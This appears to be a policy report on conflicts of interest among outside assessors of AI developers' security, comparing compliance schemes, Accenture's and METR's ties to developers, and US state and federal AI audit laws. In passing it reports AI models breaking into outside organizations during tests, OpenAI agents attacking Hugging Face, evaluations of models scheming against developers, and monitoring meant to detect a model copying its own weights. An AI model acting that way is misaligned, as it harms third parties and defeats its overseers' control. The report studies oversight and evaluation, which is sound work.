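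Existing schemes differ mainly in whether a firm may advise and assess the same client. CMMC and FedRAMP prohibit this, while SOC 2 and the payment-card scheme allow it under conditions. ISO certification is stricter on paper than either group, because the certifier cannot offer consulting to anyone.

A firm that finishes designing a client's key-management system in January 2027 would face very different restrictions depending on the scheme. If the design was meant to prepare the client for CMMC, the firm could not assess the client for the Pentagon until January 2030. For FedRAMP, it could assess the cloud service concerned from January 2029 and the client's other cloud services immediately. It could probably write a SOC 2 report in 2027, provided the client's managers had made the decisions. It could also carry out a payment-card assessment in 2027 if it used separate staff and disclosed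 the connection. It could not become an ISO 27001 certifier without giving up its management-system consulting.

None of this shows which rule produces the best assessments. There is no obvious reason for self-review to stop being a danger after two years at a cloud provider but three at a defense contractor. A firm has an interest in defending its design for as long as the client uses it. But a wait of two or three years gives the client time to change its systems and the firm's staff time to move on. It also makes it harder for a firm to offer advice and a favorable assessment as a package.

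Both federal schemes show that a client-by-client ban is workable in cybersecurity. The US government has written such a ban in a sentence or two, and assessors have agreed to work under it. But thousands of companies need these certificates, so firms have plenty of other clients to advise. The same rule might be harder to sustain in a market with only a handful of clients.

### Lawsuits and allegations

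The best-known lawsuits against a security assessor involve Trustwave, a US company that assessed payment-card security and also sold other security services. The lawsuits are weaker evidence for banning assessors from consulting than they might seem.

After thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target in late 2013, two banks sued Target and the security company Trustwave. They alleged that Trustwave had checked Target's compliance and also monitored its network. If so, Trustwave would have been judging defenses that it helped to run. Trustwave's chief executive denied that it had monitored the network, and the banks dropped their claims against it within days, so no court ruled on the allegation.

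In 2018 two insurers sued Trustwave over a theft of card data that Heartland, a payment processor, had disclosed in January 2009. The insurers, which had paid Heartland $30 million, alleged that Trustwave had missed serious weaknesses and wrongly certified Heartland as compliant. Trustwave disputed this. The insurers' main complaint was that Trustwave had done its job badly, which a firm that sold no consulting could also have done.

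The casino operator Affinity Gaming brought a case closer to self-review. Affinity hired Trustwave in 2013 to investigate and contain a theft of card data. It alleged in its complaint that Trustwave declared the breach contained while the intruders still had access, and that Mandiant, another security firm, later discovered this. Trustwave rejected the claim. Although the work was an emergency investigation and not a compliance assessment, the case illustrates the risk of asking a firm whether its own remediation worked, and the value of a second firm with no reason to defend the first firm's conclusion.

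The allegations against Delve, a US start-up that sells software for preparing compliance reports, concern the link between software vendors and SOC 2 assessors. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve of inventing evidence for its customers and drafting assessors' conclusions for partner firms to approve with little checking, TechCrunch reported. Delve denied the accusations, which remain unproven, and said that independent, licensed firms issue the final reports.

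If the claims are true, mixed services played a central part, because the company that prepared the client also wrote the assessment. An ordinary ban on consulting by assessors might not have covered this arrangement, since the firms that signed the reports did not need to sell advice themselves. The Journal of Accountancy had already warned in February 2026 that a large number of low-quality SOC 2 reports could erode confidence in all of them. The journal quoted Carl Mayes, an AICPA vice president, as saying that some firms were "leaning too heavily" on vendors' platforms without using the judgment that the standards require.

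These cases don't show how common such failures are, because most assessment reports are confidential, many disputes probably settle in private, and a client that gets an easy pass has no reason to complain. Outsiders usually learn that an assessment was poor only after a breach, and even then they have to work out whether the assessment was poor or the client undermined a good one by later changing its systems.

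### What the schemes do not test

A company can pass most of these assessments and still be an easy target for a capable state. According to the certifier's own standard (Standards Malaysia), every assessment relies on a sample, so it does not guarantee that the whole system conforms. ISO 27001 certification also concerns how a company manages risk, and a company can follow a sound process yet accept a risk that a foreign intelligence agency would exploit.

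SOC 2 reports and payment-card assessments are similarly limited in scope. A SOC 2 report evaluates a company's controls against general criteria, within boundaries that the company largely chooses. A payment-card assessment concentrates on systems that handle card data. An AI developer could protect its customers' card numbers well while keeping its model weights in a different, poorly protected part of the network.

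FedRAMP requires more technical evidence. A provider must show, for example, that a firewall exists and that it blocks the traffic it should. Under FedRAMP's longer-established process, the controls that assessors must cover every year at the two most demanding levels include exercises by a "red team", which imitates real attackers. But FedRAMP does not specify the team's budget, skill or patience, so a pass cannot be converted into one of RAND's security levels.

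CMMC comes somewhat closer at Level 3, which adds requirements intended to protect against advanced, persistent attackers. The Defense Department's own team assesses that level instead of private assessors, which avoids the consulting conflict. Even there, the assessors check whether a contractor has met the requirements and do not claim that it could withstand a state's best operation.

The simulated attacks on banks are the closest thing to a direct test, since the testers may imitate groups that work for governments, but with far fewer resources. The EU's standards require at least three testers and an active attack of at least 12 weeks, or 36 person-weeks of work. RAND's SL4 attacker has about 100 people for a year, roughly 140 times as much labor, and its SL5 attacker has about 1,000 people for several years. Many tests exceed the minimum, but no bank could pay for a realistic imitation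 of either attacker. The testers must also obey the law and avoid disrupting the bank, so they cannot bribe its engineers or tamper with its hardware in transit from the factory.

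## Who assesses AI developers' security now, and what else do they sell them?

Outside assessors of AI developers mostly test what models can do and publish very little about whether someone could steal the weights. Several have other ties to the same developers, ranging from free computing to joint sales of the developers' products. The companies often announce these ties themselves, but showing that a tie has changed a finding is much harder.

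### Testing models and testing defenses

An outside firm can test a model's hacking skills by having it try to break into a practice network. To test whether someone could steal the model, the firm would have to attack the developer's own network, or at least inspect it closely. The results of one test are little help in predicting the results of the other. Most of the well-known outside organizations test models, and organizations that do this usually call themselves evaluators.

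| Type of body | Examples | What it mainly examines | Possible other ties to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification and accounting firms | Schellman | Company-wide security controls and management | Other certificates and tests |
| Penetration-testing firms | Rarely named in public | Networks, websites and apps | Advice and remediation |
| Specialist AI companies | Irregular, Goodfire | Models' hacking skills or inner workings | Joint research, help with fixing models |
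| Large consulting firms | Accenture | Models' behavior and safeguards | Selling and installing the developers' models |
| Nonprofit evaluators | METR, SecureBio, Transluce | Dangerous abilities and misbehavior | Free access and computing |
| Government institutes | The US and UK AI institutes | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | Governments that also buy the developers' products |

Public information about developers' defenses comes mainly from certificates. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that Schellman had certified it against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Anthropic and OpenAI also advertise ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports, neither of which measures resistance to attacks by a capable state. Customers can usually see the details only on request and in confidence. Even less is public about penetration testers, who imitate attackers to find weaknesses.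 Developers rarely publish the testers' reports or name their firms, so outsiders can't check what else those firms sell the developers.

Developers say more about outside tests of their models. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and the US and UK government institutes as outside assessors it had worked with. Apollo had tested OpenAI's o1 model for scheming, or secretly working against its developer's aims. METR had tested how well the model could work on its own and do AI research.

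Anthropic also lets outsiders review parts of its risk reports, in which it argues that the danger from its models is acceptable. METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 report's section on the danger of models automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. For a pilot review in 2025, METR also interviewed key employees. Neither review tested whether someone could steal the models' weights.

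When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said it used more than 100 controls to protect its model weights, including limits on how quickly data can leave its network. This disclosure is useful, but it is the company's own account of its defenses.

### Irregular

Irregular, known as Pattern Labs until 2025, tests how well AI models can hack. OpenAI and Anthropic have both cited its results in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Only a handful of companies train such models, so losing one as a customer could hurt Irregular badly. Sequoia Capital, which co-led Irregular's $80 million funding round in 2025, has also invested in OpenAI.

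In June 2025 Irregular also published a white paper with Anthropic on confidential inference, a way of running a model that keeps its weights encrypted except inside protected hardware. One of Irregular's founders, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, and so helped define the security levels that an assessor might apply to a developer.

A developer would want this expertise in an assessor, but it could create a self-review threat. If Anthropic built a system on the white paper's principles and hired Irregular to assess it, Irregular would be judging its own ideas. The paper is evidence that the two companies did research together, but not that Irregular has ever assessed Anthropic's defenses.

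In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three outside organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Accounts of the incidents named Irregular, but this does not establish that Irregular was to blame. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic sent Congress a letter, which it later walked back, calling the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration".

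The developer and the evaluator each have a reason to prefer one explanation of what went wrong, because their reputations are at stake. A badly built test would make whoever set it up look careless, while a model with dangerous aims would be a much bigger problem for its developer. Neither should therefore be the only one to investigate. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, both nonprofits, examine what had happened.

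The incidents also drew attention to the evaluators' security. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reported that Anthropic had imposed security requirements on them. That seems reasonable, because an evaluator may run the developer's model on its own network. METR, an evaluator, disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An assessor of weight security would be a more attractive target, because its files would describe the weaknesses in a developer's defenses.

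### Anthropic and Accenture

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture, one of the world's largest consulting firms. Accenture will provide embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Faculty will test models and their safeguards, try to make the models misbehave, and assess their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. The announced work does not include checking how well Anthropic protects its model weights.

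Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for its work, although Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, Anthropic will also use other evaluators, and Accenture will also evaluate other developers.

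Accenture was already helping to sell Anthropic's products. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group and would launch a joint offering for corporate technology chiefs, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use Claude. The companies also agreed to invest together in a center inside Accenture for designing new AI products. Accenture now advertises a "ready-made bench of Claude experts" and a security platform, Cyber.AI, that it launched with Anthropic.

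Faculty's evaluators could therefore find a problem that makes Claude harder for their colleagues at Accenture to sell. This is a self-interest threat similar to EY's conflict when it was both PeopleSoft's auditor and its business partner, although the SEC's rules do not apply to Accenture's work here. Self-review is a smaller danger as long as Faculty tests Anthropic's models and safeguards, but it would become serious if Faculty had to judge how Claude behaves in systems that Accenture's consultants had installed.

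Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole probably doesn't depend on Anthropic financially. Its revenue is about $70 billion a year, so even if Anthropic's entire $200 million a year went to Accenture, that would be only about 0.3% of the total. But the people running Faculty or the Claude business group could have far more at stake, just as Enron mattered more to Andersen's partner in Houston than to the firm as a whole.

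A public letter signed by more than 100 AI researchers on the day of the announcement is stricter. It says evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies, a test Accenture would almost certainly fail.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, mention the deal in a broader criticism of outside evaluation. They argue that the developer controls the terms whether it pays for an evaluation or merely permits one, and that the practice depends on the goodwill of a few companies. Some of these researchers work for organizations with an interest in AI evaluation, so they may compete with Accenture for this work, but their point about who controls the terms is still sound.

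Accenture announced a partnership with OpenAI a few days before its similar deal with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Accenture therefore has less reason to favor one developer over the other, but it has a reason to reassure businesses that AI products are safe to buy. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, "so independence and transparency are critical". The arrangement is too new to judge by its reports, so the criticism to date concerns Accenture's ties rather than its findings.

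### The embedded evaluators

The Accenture deal followed a September 12 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would offer similar access. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent evaluation but does not specify how to carry it out.

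By mid-October, Anthropic had given METR the access it had promised. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

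| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named in the report |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

Anthropic said that its partnerships with evaluators other than METR, which include Accenture, were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. The September announcement, however, had described embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's.

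According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, METR's embedded team must keep its work separate even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it will consider sharing it when a question requires it. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners.

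OpenAI announced its own program in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, but their assignments concern how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them.

| Assessor | Assignment | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may interview |
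| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a planned test of its monitoring | METR sets priorities within agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, unpaid; OpenAI approves the team |
| Goodfire | Analyzing models' inner workings to fix problems during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

METR's test of monitoring is the most relevant of these to weight security, because a system that detects a model misusing its access might also detect the model copying its own weights. The test would be much less useful for judging protection against human thieves.

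Goodfire both assesses OpenAI's models and helps fix them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* described its task as analyzing models during training "for debugging and alignment", with some findings to be published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire's work may be very useful to OpenAI's researchers, but outsiders should not treat its findings as an independent assessment of models it has helped to fix.

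Apollo has a less obvious version of the same problem. In 2025 it published research with OpenAI on training models not to scheme. One of the claims it will now assess is that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to subvert their developers. If OpenAI used methods from that research, Apollo might have to judge the results of its own ideas. The joint research is public and is not evidence that Apollo has been lenient.

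Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. OpenAI pays for the computing but gives Transluce and its staff no money, and it reviews the team for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". It can ask for more, and will report what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

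Critics thought OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the program appeared much more restrictive than he had suggested. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that such programs had no standards yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

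Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors could investigate and had set different terms for each of them. The magazine disclosed its own conflict of interest, which is that its parent organization has sued OpenAI. But Transluce's published terms support part of the criticism, since OpenAI approves the team and decides on requests for more access.

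Some of these limits would be sensible for an assessor of weight security, because access creates risk. But a developer could also use them to reject a strict reviewer or keep one away from a weak system. Transluce's promise to list refused requests is a partial safeguard, since readers could see what the assessor could not examine.

### The dispute over publication

Evaluators and developers also disagreed about who should control the reports. In his September essay, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the negotiations as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publications as late as October 5. The companies feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets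 or take them to competitors. The parties discussed having the developer's employees watch evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Anthropic's position had apparently softened by October 8. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports but wanted to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

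These terms leave some room for disagreement about what is confidential. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Under Apollo's agreement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

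Secrecy would be harder to avoid in a report on weight security, because the developer could often justify removing the evidence for the most serious findings.

### Influence without consulting

METR sells nothing to AI developers, but its independence is still open to doubt. It takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. It planned to use its own funds for its embedded work at Anthropic. But developers have given it free model access and computing credits, and critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

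These ties could create a familiarity threat, but they do not show that METR has been lenient with Anthropic. Mowshowitz summarized one METR review as questioning the method of Anthropic's risk report while agreeing that the risk was low. Either an honest or a lenient reviewer could have reached that conclusion.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack provides better evidence of pressure. Researchers from METR and Redwood were originally given two days at OpenAI, which grew to six over three visits. They received a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. There was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, and they acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers.

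OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the resulting report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings, praised the access they eventually received, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had influenced their decisions when drafting, editing and redacting the report.

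## What do AI laws and bills say about assessors' independence?

None of the main American AI laws and bills of 2026 has a list of forbidden services like the one in section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. California comes closest, because it will bar many assessors from judging their own work. Illinois prohibits financial interests between a developer and its assessor, a ban that may or may not cover consulting. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would let a federal official write most of the rules on conflicts of interest.

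Lawmakers often use the word "auditor" for an assessor who examines a developer's AI practices rather than its accounts. They have also borrowed some safeguards from accounting, such as the ban on fees that depend on the result.

### Illinois and the meaning of "financial interest"

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI developers, when its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The House had passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The audits must begin in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argued that Illinois, California and New York have in effect set a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states.

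Each year, an outside assessor will check whether a large developer has complied with the law's requirements for its framework, a published plan for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must address cybersecurity, so the audit should normally cover the protection of model weights. But the law requires the assessor to have expertise in the safety of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An assessor who can test whether a model gives dangerous answers may know little about protecting a network from foreign spies.

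According to Morrison Foerster, neither the developer nor the assessor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's results. A developer that offered $2 million for a favorable report and $1 million for a critical one would clearly break the rule on payment. If it instead hinted at a $5 million contract for the assessor to redesign its cryptographic key management the following year, whether that was allowed would depend largely on what "financial interest" means.

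On a narrow reading, a financial interest is a stake in a company, such as shares or a loan. An accountant would probably read the phrase this way, because the SEC's independence rule treats investments and loans separately from non-audit services. A consulting contract does not give a firm a stake in its customer. The law also allows the developer to pay for the audit, so a fee alone cannot create a forbidden interest. On this reading, a firm could design a developer's defenses and then assess them.

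A broader reading would include any substantial sum the assessor could gain or lose, including consulting fees. A 2025 version of California's AB 1405 offers some support for this reading. It barred assessors from having a financial interest in a client "other than financial compensation" for the audit, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. That exception would have been unnecessary if fees never counted as a financial interest, and it did not cover fees for other work. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also describes the Illinois requirement broadly, as being independent and free from financial conflicts.

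The narrow reading fits the usual meaning of the words better, but the broad one does more to protect the people relying on the report. The California exception is only modest evidence, because it comes from another state's bill and legislators often add exceptions to remove doubt. A cautious developer would hire an assessor that sells it nothing else. Illinois's emergency management agency, which can issue guidance in consultation with the attorney general, could clarify whether consulting counts.

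The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Carahsoft, a technology vendor.

### The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties. The House referred it to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as introduced, so its rules are not yet binding.

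The bill has two main groups of developers, which it defines by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

| Group | Revenue | AI spending | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual compliance audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Annual compliance audit and ongoing assessment by a licensed body |

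The compliance audit in section 4(c) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closely resembles the one in Illinois. The bill would bar a developer from hiring an assessor if either had "a financial interest in the other", and from making payment depend on the results. It defines 22 terms but not "financial interest", so a consulting firm could make the same argument as in Illinois.

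The bill would require the audit report to describe the assessor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest. The report would also have to describe any conflicts of the people who worked on the audit, such as an engineer's past job with the developer. But the bill does not expressly require the report to list the assessing firm's other contracts, so a large consulting deal could go unmentioned if nobody on the audit team worked on it.

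Weight security is in scope, since the developer's framework must cover how the developer protects nonpublic weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer". However, the assessor would measure the developer against the developer's own framework. In its report, the assessor would describe whether the developer had substantially complied, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and recommend any ways to improve compliance. If the framework required two people to approve any emergency recovery of the encryption keys, the assessor would check that they do. The bill does not expressly require the assessor to decide whether this control was enough to stop a foreign intelligence agency.

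The government could raise that standard. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Developers would also have to report any unauthorized access to their weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The Under Secretary could then compare reported thefts with earlier assessments, although this would miss thefts that nobody noticed.

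### Licensed verification organizations

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems or developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would judge both whether a developer's framework and practices were adequate and whether the developer followed its own plan. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to tone down the final version before the government saw it.

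The bill leaves the definition of a conflict of interest to regulation. Section 3(c) directs the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts and funding, including reports on an IVO's funding sources and checks on its staff and leaders. The rules are meant to ensure "adequate independence from the artificial intelligence industry". An applicant must show this independence to get a license, and loses the license if a material change compromises its independence.

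Because the wording refers to the whole industry, the Under Secretary could use it to justify a sector-wide ban. A firm that consults for one developer and assesses its competitor is independent of the company it assesses, but not of the industry. The word "adequate" would equally allow a client-by-client ban, a limit on income from developers, or little more than disclosure. An official who wanted a strong market of experienced IVOs might choose a very different rule from one who was mainly worried about capture by the industry.

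Section 5 does not repeat the compliance audit's bans on financial interests and payment for results. The bans would apply to an IVO only if the Under Secretary extended them by regulation or the IVO also did the same developer's compliance audit. The person in charge of each assessment must certify that the IVO is free of conflicts "as defined by regulations", but those regulations do not exist yet.

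An IVO could hire specialists to do part of the work, but they would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules. This would matter for weight security because many of today's best-known outside assessors test models, and would probably need a separate security firm to examine a developer's network. Without this provision, an independent IVO could hire the firm that built the network's defenses to examine them.

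### When recommending a fix becomes self-review

An IVO would have to recommend fixes as well as find problems, and then judge the developer's response. The bill sets out the process in detail:

1. The IVO reports any weaknesses and recommends corrective actions.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or plans to do.
3. The IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
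4. The developer sends that opinion to the Under Secretary, within 30 days of receiving the original report.

A license applicant must also submit its procedure for "prescribing and assessing implementation of corrective action". Every IVO would therefore give some advice and later check how the developer had used it. An assessor can identify what is wrong without designing the solution, so this is not necessarily self-review.

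If an IVO finds that one administrator, acting alone, can recover a developer's encryption keys, it could require that recovery take at least two people and let the developer's engineers choose the method. It would then check their work when it returned. If the IVO instead selected the approval software, wrote the recovery procedure and decided who holds the passwords, it would later be judging its own design, even if the developer's staff did the installation.

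The rules for financial auditors and ISO certifiers set a similar limit. "Prescribing" could cover a general requirement or a detailed design, so the Under Secretary would need to clarify in regulations how specific an IVO may be.

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if models it verified fail to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. The IVO can keep its license by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure happened because the developer did not carry out the fix. This gives the IVO a strong reason to report weaknesses, which should discourage leniency.

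But if the developer carries out the fix exactly as recommended and it doesn't work, the IVO loses that defense. If new information leads the IVO to conclude that its recommendations are no longer adequate, it must tell the government within seven days, and doing so could provide evidence for revoking its license. The IVO therefore has a reason to keep believing in its fix, even if the developer never paid it for consulting.

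Under the bill, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings or see whether a developer had carried out the recommended actions. The bill does not require a different IVO to do this work. Using one would remove the self-review threat, but it would also let another group of outsiders into the developer's systems.

### Penalties, immunity and oversight

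Under the FRONTIER Act, developers that broke the rules on IVO assessments would face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The act would forbid IVOs to knowingly misrepresent their findings, but the fines in that section would apply only to developers. The main penalty for an IVO would be the loss of its license.

The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, unless there was clear and convincing evidence that an IVO's willful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. This immunity applies to losses from a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of several specified ways. It therefore probably would not cover a model theft that led to no disaster.

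This immunity would reduce the fear of lawsuits, which DeFond and colleagues suggested helps keep financial auditors honest. An assessor might reasonably refuse the work without some protection, since a single disaster could cost it far more than it earns in fees. But the more Congress protected IVOs from lawsuits, the more it would have to rely on strict conflict-of-interest rules and a regulator willing to revoke licenses.

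The bill would also require the head of the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to report each year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, and what threatens their independence from the AI industry. These reports could help Congress decide whether enough firms exist to support a strict ban.

### California's ban on judging one's own work

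California passed two laws on outside assessors in 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text of one of them, SB 813, which the governor approved on September 9 as chapter 179 of that year's laws. The law does not create an AI safety commission, though some descriptions still present it as a proposal to do so. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators also dropped an earlier provision that would have helped developers in court if an approved organization had certified their models.

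SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to develop a process for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The agency must consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest and keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgment. An IVO may accept "reasonable market rates" from a company it assesses, but no payment that depends on the result. The IVO should have no "operational or management dependence" on the company and remain free from the company's control.

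These criteria would not necessarily stop an IVO from consulting. A large security firm could design a developer's key-management system without its own business depending on that developer, but it would be reviewing its own work if it later assessed the system. SB 813 would also require the agency to align its criteria with existing assurance standards where practicable, but the rules for ISO certification and SOC 2 reports differ on consulting.

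This law does not require developers to use IVOs. An IVO must report each year on changes to its funding that bear on its independence. The agency must develop procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO's designation, taking into account conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. Considering cybersecurity is sensible because an IVO may hold details of a developer's defenses.

The other law, AB 1405, is much closer to a ban on mixed services. From 2029, anyone who conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must register with the state. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered assessor may not evaluate its "own work", which includes any system, process or control that it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated for the auditee".

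This rule would normally stop a firm from assessing a key-management system that it had designed or installed. The rule has no time limit, so the firm could not become eligible by waiting two or three years, as it could under the federal cybersecurity schemes. But the firm could apparently do unrelated consulting for the client, as long as this did not break a separate rule against relationships that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence.

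That separate rule covers business relationships as well as financial ones. It could affect a firm that sells a developer's products, as Accenture does for Anthropic, even if the firm had never worked on the developer's defenses. The law gives no percentage of revenue or list of forbidden deals, so someone would have to decide whether the relationship was serious enough.

Advice could also be harder to classify than design. An assessor must, if appropriate, describe measures that would fix each weakness. If the developer follows a one-sentence recommendation, the assessor probably has not "materially designed" the result, but a 40-page plan with diagrams and software settings probably would count as design. Many recommendations will fall between the two, so the agency may need to clarify the rule by regulation.

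### The gaps in AB 1405

The largest gap is for licensed accounting firms, which automatically satisfy AB 1405's independence rules if they follow their profession's own standards, including the AICPA's code of conduct. As with SOC 2 reports, that code often lets a firm advise and assess a client in the same year, provided the client's managers make the decisions. An accounting firm could therefore be allowed to assess defenses it had helped design, while a specialist security firm that had done the same work would be barred.

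The exemption may spare accountants from following two sets of rules, but self-review is just as much of a problem when the firm has an accounting license. The exemption could also give accounting firms a commercial advantage over security specialists, because only accounting firms could sell a developer both services. If the state found a violation by an accounting firm, the California Board of Accountancy would investigate it.

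Limits on individuals are fairly weak. A firm may not assign someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, that person worked for the developer with material responsibility for the matter under review. This rule covers the developer's former employees but may not cover its former consultants. If an engineer at one security firm designs a developer's defenses and then joins a second firm, the ban on a firm judging its own work might not apply either, because the second firm did not design them. The Pentagon's three-year rule would still apply to the engineer at the second firm.

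Assessors also may not seek or accept a job with a client while they are working on its audit. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from accepting one for a year afterward. Under the enacted version, a lead assessor could sign a favorable report and start discussing a job with the developer days later. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act usually requires a company to find a new auditor if someone who worked on its audit moves straight into a senior financial post there.

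Some important assessments may fall outside the law, because a covered audit examines controls that are "necessary for compliance with state law". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier AI developers to publish and follow a framework that includes measures to secure unreleased weights. An assessor checking compliance with that framework would probably need to register. If an insurer wanted a firm to test the same defenses against RAND's SL3, that firm might not need to register, because no state law requires a developer to reach SL3.

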